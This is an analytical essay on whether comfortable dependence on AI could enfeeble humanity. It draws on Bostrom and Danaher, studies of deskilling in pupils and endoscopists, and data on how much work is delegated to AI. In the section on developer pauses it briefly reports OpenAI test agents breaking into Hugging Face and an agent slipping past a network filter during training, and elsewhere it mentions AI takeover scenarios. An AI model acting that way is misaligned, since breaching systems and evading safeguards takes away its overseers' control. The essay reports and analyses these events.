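In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom separates two problems. The first is shallow redundancy, where machines do all the paid work, which Bostrom thinks could largely be solved by a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to solve because effort becomes unnecessary even in private life. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI could put new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. Arena Magazine describes a more troubling example from the book, in which an AI nanny would raise a child better than the parents could.

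Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. According to Hammerton, Bostrom argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of purpose, and that AI could set people absorbing tasks, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also questions whether life would lack meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life.

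Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the compensation is enough. Supporters of the fifth premise face the same difficulty, because they have to show that the missing purpose was worth more than everything the dependants still enjoy.

People can also be redundant without being enfeebled. Chess players are already in this position, and the best of them are stronger than ever. The people in *Deep Utopia* might be more capable than anyone alive today. If an AI could put an engineer's skills into someone's brain overnight and would do so on request, people could recover their lost abilities. Bostrom's optimism about such people doesn't fully carry over to a humanity that has forgotten how things work and cannot relearn.

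The philosopher John Danaher takes the loss of agency more seriously in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of paid work, which he considers bad for most workers, but fears that automation will weaken the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. In his "Cyborg Utopia", people try to keep up with machines by merging with them. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which they stop trying to run the world and spend their time on games and other low-stakes pursuits. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles and thought that people in a utopia would mostly play games.

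The players in Danaher's utopia would have real skills, emotions and friendships, so it is not an experience machine. It could satisfy many people who value achievement. But humanity would give up much of its ability to steer its civilization, so this utopia offers no protection against permanent moral mistakes.

Iain M. Banks imagined a more adventurous version in his novels about the Culture, a civilization run by superintelligent "Minds". Its human citizens don't need to work and have almost no laws. In "The State of the Art" (1989), a citizen named Linter decides to stay on Earth in the 1970s, and the ship that brought him tries to change his mind but lets him stay. In the less reassuring *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a bored champion into joining a distant tournament, and the Culture uses him to bring down a cruel empire without telling him the plan. The result is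 good, but Sparrow could fairly cite the story as an example of domination by friendly machines.

### Infants, patients and everyone else

Philosophers including Eva Kittay and Alasdair MacIntyre have argued that dependence is a normal part of human life, and that moral theories go wrong when they treat the self-sufficient adult as the standard case. Everyone begins life completely dependent on others. Stephen Hawking relied on nurses and machines for decades while he did celebrated work in physics. Almost nobody in a modern city could make their own antibiotics, shoes or electricity.

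These examples show that needing help doesn't ruin a life, but they differ from comfortable dependence on AI. Infants outgrow their dependence. Most adults who rely on farmers and doctors also do something for other people, whereas machines would need nothing from the people who depended on them. But some people with severe lifelong disabilities receive far more practical help than they can return and can still have good lives, so a good life doesn't require an equal exchange.

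The comparison is less informative about humanity as a whole. If no human could perform surgery, every individual might still be healthy and happy, but humanity would have lost an ability. Whether that loss is a further harm depends on whether human achievement matters apart from its effects on people's lives.

Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that AI is an existential danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People may lose abilities and experiences they consider essential to being human, such as making judgments, thinking critically and coming across things by chance. The species would survive, but its way of life would be poorer. The essay also dismisses large-scale physical danger because AI was so limited in 2023, but its argument about what people may lose does not depend on those limits.

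For Bostrom and Ord, a poorer way of life would be an existential catastrophe only if most of the future's value were lost. Losing chance encounters would probably fall well short of that. If people stopped caring about anything, as Rousse fears, the loss might be large enough on almost any theory of value except hedonism.

### Four versions of a comfortable future

The table below shows whether each of four versions of the scenario would be an existential catastrophe if one thing mattered far more than anything else. In the first, people are happy but cannot leave the arrangement. In the second, the AI would teach anyone who asked and hand back land and tools, but nobody ever asks. In the third, people live idly on Earth while AI creates great value around other stars. In the fourth, people cannot leave at first, but the arrangement ends after 500 years and they recover all their abilities.

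| What matters most | Happy but cannot leave | Could leave but never wish to | Idle while AI creates value elsewhere | Ends after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How pleasant human lives are | No | No | No | No |
| Whether people get what they want | No, unless many want to leave | No | No, unless many want to leave | No |
| Human achievement | Yes, if games and art count for little | Yes, if unused potential counts as lost | Yes, if games and art count for little | No |
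| Freedom from domination | Yes | Yes, if the AI could withdraw its offer | Yes, if the AI could overrule people | No |
| Total value created by anyone | Yes, if far more value was possible | Yes, if far more value was possible | No | No |

A way out that nobody uses would matter a great deal to someone who values freedom but not to a hedonist, although Sparrow would ask whether the AI could withdraw it. A real way out would also contradict the third premise, because people could reverse the loss in practice and every generation would be choosing to delegate. Under Ord's definition, it is doubtful that such dependence would destroy humanity's potential, since people could still use it. Bostrom's unconsummated realization fits better, because it concerns what a civilization actually does with its abilities.

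Whether the version with AI around other stars is an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether the machines are conscious. If they are, humanity's potential may be intact in Bostrom and Ord's broad sense of "humanity". If they aren't, a hedonist would see little value in their cities, though the humans on Earth would still be happy.

If the arrangement ends after 500 years, it is not an existential catastrophe on any of these theories. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for 100 years, about 50 billion people would spend their lives in dependence. Krook would presumably consider that one of the greatest harms in history. But a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and 500 years is 0.05 per cent of that, so humanity would still have nearly all of its future ahead of it.

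An existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme has to be permanent, but it doesn't have to involve dependence, since a skilled, independent society that stagnated forever would also count. Dependence matters mainly because it could make a bad arrangement permanent by removing people's ability to leave it. On theories that value achievement or autonomy, dependence also harms people for as long as it lasts.

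The fifth premise doesn't follow from the first four. A supporter has to add that human achievement or freedom makes up most of the future's value, that far more value was possible and the machines won't create it either, or that people's values are badly mistaken and the AI will preserve them. Each is a respectable position, but a hedonist or an admirer of the Culture could reasonably reject any of them.

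People who cannot decide between these theories can still compare the first two versions. Under every theory in the table, a future with a way out is at least as good as the same future without one, and under some it is much better. A legal right to leave would not be enough, because people who had grown up without seeing anyone repair a machine or argue over a law would need some experience of both before they could judge whether they wanted to leave.

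## How plausible is the scenario, given AI as it stands?

As of late 2026, there is little direct evidence that using AI weakens people's skills. Most of it comes from pupils and doctors who had used AI for a few weeks or months and then worked without it. There is more evidence about how fast people are delegating work to AI, but much of it comes from the companies that sell AI.

### Pupils who practised with GPT-4

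*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

The groups differed only in how they practiced. One group had notes and textbooks. A second also had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT and built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, the same program with the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. The scores below, out of 100, combine the first group's average with each program's estimated effect, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

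| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch and skipped the thinking. The message pupils most often sent it was "What is the answer?" Its answer was right only about half the time, so its mistakes might have misled them, but the researchers found little sign that pupils did especially badly on exam questions that matched the practice problems it got wrong. The pupils mistakenly believed they had learned as much as the others.

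Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the trial covered one subject at one school when chatbots were new, and measured only short-term results. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it showed how much pupils had learned that day, not whether they had lost a skill. The 17 per cent figure is an average gap between two groups, but Park and colleagues treated it as a decline over four sessions when they fitted their model's rate of forgetting.

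### Endoscopists who worked without AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to detect adenomas.

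According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). Their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the statistical margin runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects overreliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025). But the study did not randomize patients, and those examined later may have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

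A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they gave it up. Among less experienced doctors the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same.

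Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But AI had made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians even while they used it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they would have lost little skill to begin with.

Both results fall far short of a civilization losing its skills. The Polish doctors kept about four-fifths of their detection rate, and a Turkish pupil who failed to learn something in one session could ask a teacher about it in the next. Enfeeblement would require a nearly total loss of skills that lasted for generations and affected teachers too.

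The Turkish trial is the more relevant of the two, because enfeeblement depends on newcomers failing to learn. It also shows that the harm depends on the program's design, since both programs used the same AI model. But GPT Tutor's safeguards relied on teachers who knew the mathematics and could predict their pupils' mistakes. A society that had lost such teachers would have to trust AI to write its own safeguards.

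### How much people delegate in late 2026

Delegation has probably gone furthest at the companies that build AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, and human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer produces eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

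Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic says that people supervise even the work Claude leads, and that no part of the research it measured is fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

In November, the research organization METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*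 puts the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and adds that staff used the models mainly as assistants. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. More generally, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

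Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. This is a sign of how much they still need people, but it also gives a company a reason to reduce the waiting by having agents ask for input less often.

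Human review protects people only if reviewers can tell when AI is wrong and are willing to say so. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, all these readers had the skill to do better and did not use it. Human review also depends on how many agents each person supervises. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call it crucial to establish how many one person can oversee without tiring or missing errors.

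The training of beginners may already be changing. The junior share of Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But the company was growing fast, and if its technical hiring tripled over that period, it hired as many beginners as before. Anthropic also interviewed 58 customers for a report published on 23 November. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, but only two customers said automation had cost employees their jobs, according to a Japanese summary from HeadTopics (2026).

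Most firms are far behind Anthropic in using AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Even those firms may not depend on it. A shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot, for example, can go back to writing them itself.

Use also varies widely between countries. One edition of Anthropic's Economic Index found that use of Claude in Singapore was 4.6 times what would be expected from the size of its working-age population, while in Nigeria it was 0.2 times. These figures leave out other companies' models, but they suggest that the fourth premise, a loss that extends to all of humanity, is far from coming true.

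### Developers could still switch systems off

AI developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

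In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models.

These pauses are good evidence that people had not lost control of AI development. They are weaker evidence about dependence, because most of the work that stopped was on future models, which no hospital or power station relied on yet. The developers also had older models to fall back on, as programmers did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June. A harder test would be to withdraw all advanced models from customers who had reorganized their work around them.

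Competition discourages even the easier kind of pause. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together, because a company that paused alone would only change who leads. A company may therefore be able to pause for two weeks but not for two years.

### "People have always depended on tools"

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an early complaint about a labour-saving technology, writing. Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who turns it down because he thinks people will stop exercising their memories and seem wise without being so. Few people today can recite an epic poem, so the king was partly right. But writing let people build up far more knowledge than anyone could memorize. Most people also rely on specialists for food, medicine and electricity, and are much better off for it.

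This history is a strong reason to doubt that losing any particular skill is a disaster. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people who relied on writing still had to think. Someone has to read and understand a book before using it to decide what to do about a failing transformer. Specialists can also train successors. AI could replace both the book and the specialist. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, describes what might follow when such a system fails: "There's no human you can point to who can fix it" (quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*).

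The king's second complaint has also held up better than his first. The Turkish pupils who copied answers from GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the other pupils.

### "People keep skills for pleasure and status"

A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess is more popular now than it was then. People also forge knives, sail old ships and run steam railways without any economic need. Some of these hobbies preserve industrial skills. In 2008, forty years after British Railways stopped running steam trains on its main lines, British enthusiasts completed *Tornado*, a new full-size express steam locomotive.

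*Tornado* shows how much enthusiasts can do and where they need help. No British works could make the boiler, so the builders ordered it from a German works that still had the equipment and staff. The project took about 18 years, even in a country full of engineers and machine shops.

People who practise skills for pleasure or status tend to choose ones that they can practise alone and cheaply and that others can admire, such as chess, gardening and carpentry. Making antibiotics or balancing a national grid requires expensive equipment, a large team and long hours of dull, careful work. Hobbyists would probably keep enough skills alive to make a total loss unlikely, but skills might still be lost in industries that other industries depend on.

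### "Institutions notice when skills decline"

Aviation is the best example. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Four years later, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

Researchers also found out which skills were at risk. Experiments with airline pilots, which Park and colleagues cite, suggest that the pilots' hand-flying skills held up well but that about 40 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness. An airline can use such results to decide what pilots should practise in a simulator.

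Other professions have begun to respond much earlier. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. One law firm in Anthropic's November report noticed that its junior lawyers learned less once AI wrote first drafts, so it now has junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together.

But aviation had unusual advantages. Crashes are public, investigators can usually find their cause, and regulators can ground an airline. Medicine lacks these advantages. Before independent researchers had evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model, hundreds of American hospitals were using it to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Sánchez explains that doctors had not recognized how poor it was because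 they saw its warnings one patient at a time.

Institutions can respond to a loss of skill only if someone measures it. The Polish study was possible because the doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI and recorded the results. If they had used AI every time, nobody could have measured the loss. A rule requiring people to regularly do some of their work without AI would keep this evidence available, whether or not it preserved their skills. But few fields have such rules so far, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that education and governance are struggling to keep up with AI.

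### "AI will spread slowly"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a capable system is invented, people still have to turn it into useful products, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned whole buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards controlling AI, which would keep people involved.

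The Census figures fit this view. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would take another 13 years to reach 100 per cent, and many of those firms would still use it for only a few tasks. But adoption may not rise at a constant rate, and Anthropic handed over most of its coding to AI in about a year and a half.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes and keep alternatives working, but it does not rule out enfeeblement, which is also slow. A profession that stops training newcomers takes about forty years to disappear, so a technology that took three decades to spread could still be in use after the last people who knew how to work without it were gone. Gradual change might even be harder to resist, because no single year would look like a crisis. And if people's main job becomes controlling AI, they will need enough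 skill to recognize when to overrule it, which the radiologists often failed to recognize.

### "Something else would happen first"

The hardest objection to answer is that AI capable of enfeebling humanity could transform the world before a generation had time to lose its skills. To enfeeble humanity, AI would have to do nearly all essential work, including repairing and improving itself, for longer than a working lifetime. Systems that capable might seize power within a few years, or help a small group of people to do so. They might also cure ageing, so that the last human engineers did not die of old age, or teach people so well that nobody needed to stay ignorant.

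If each year brings a 3 per cent chance of some event that ends the slide into dependence, for better or worse, the chance that forty years pass without one is about 30 per cent (0.97 multiplied by itself forty times). At 5 per cent a year, it is about 13 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but METR's finding that AI is already speeding up its own development is a reason not to expect forty years without such an event.

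One reply is that skills could start to disappear before AI can do everything, because people may invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A profession could also lose most of its ability to check AI's work long before its last member retires.

Another reply is that takeover and enfeeblement could both happen. If weakened people failed to recognize a dangerous AI system, as Critch and Krueger fear, partial enfeeblement could help cause the takeover that was supposed to come first. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". AI would then take over without seizing power, which could leave enough time for people to forget their skills.

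These replies make partial enfeeblement more plausible than complete enfeeblement. For humanity to lose its abilities permanently, AI would have to be powerful enough to replace people everywhere, and the world would have to stay calm for the two or three generations it would take people to forget their skills. Both could happen if AI systems remain obedient and governments remain stable, but this is unlikely.

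### No one has put a number on it

No known survey or forecast gives a probability for enfeeblement. Chooi lists gradual disempowerment among his top worries, alongside engineered pandemics and destructive cyberattacks, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

The closest thing to an estimate is a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Each researcher gave a single number for both outcomes, so the survey can't separate those who expected AI to kill everyone from those who expected it to leave people comfortable but helpless. Many may not have considered dependence. A useful survey would have to ask separately how likely people are to lose the ability to run essential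 systems, and how likely they are to regain it within, say, a century.
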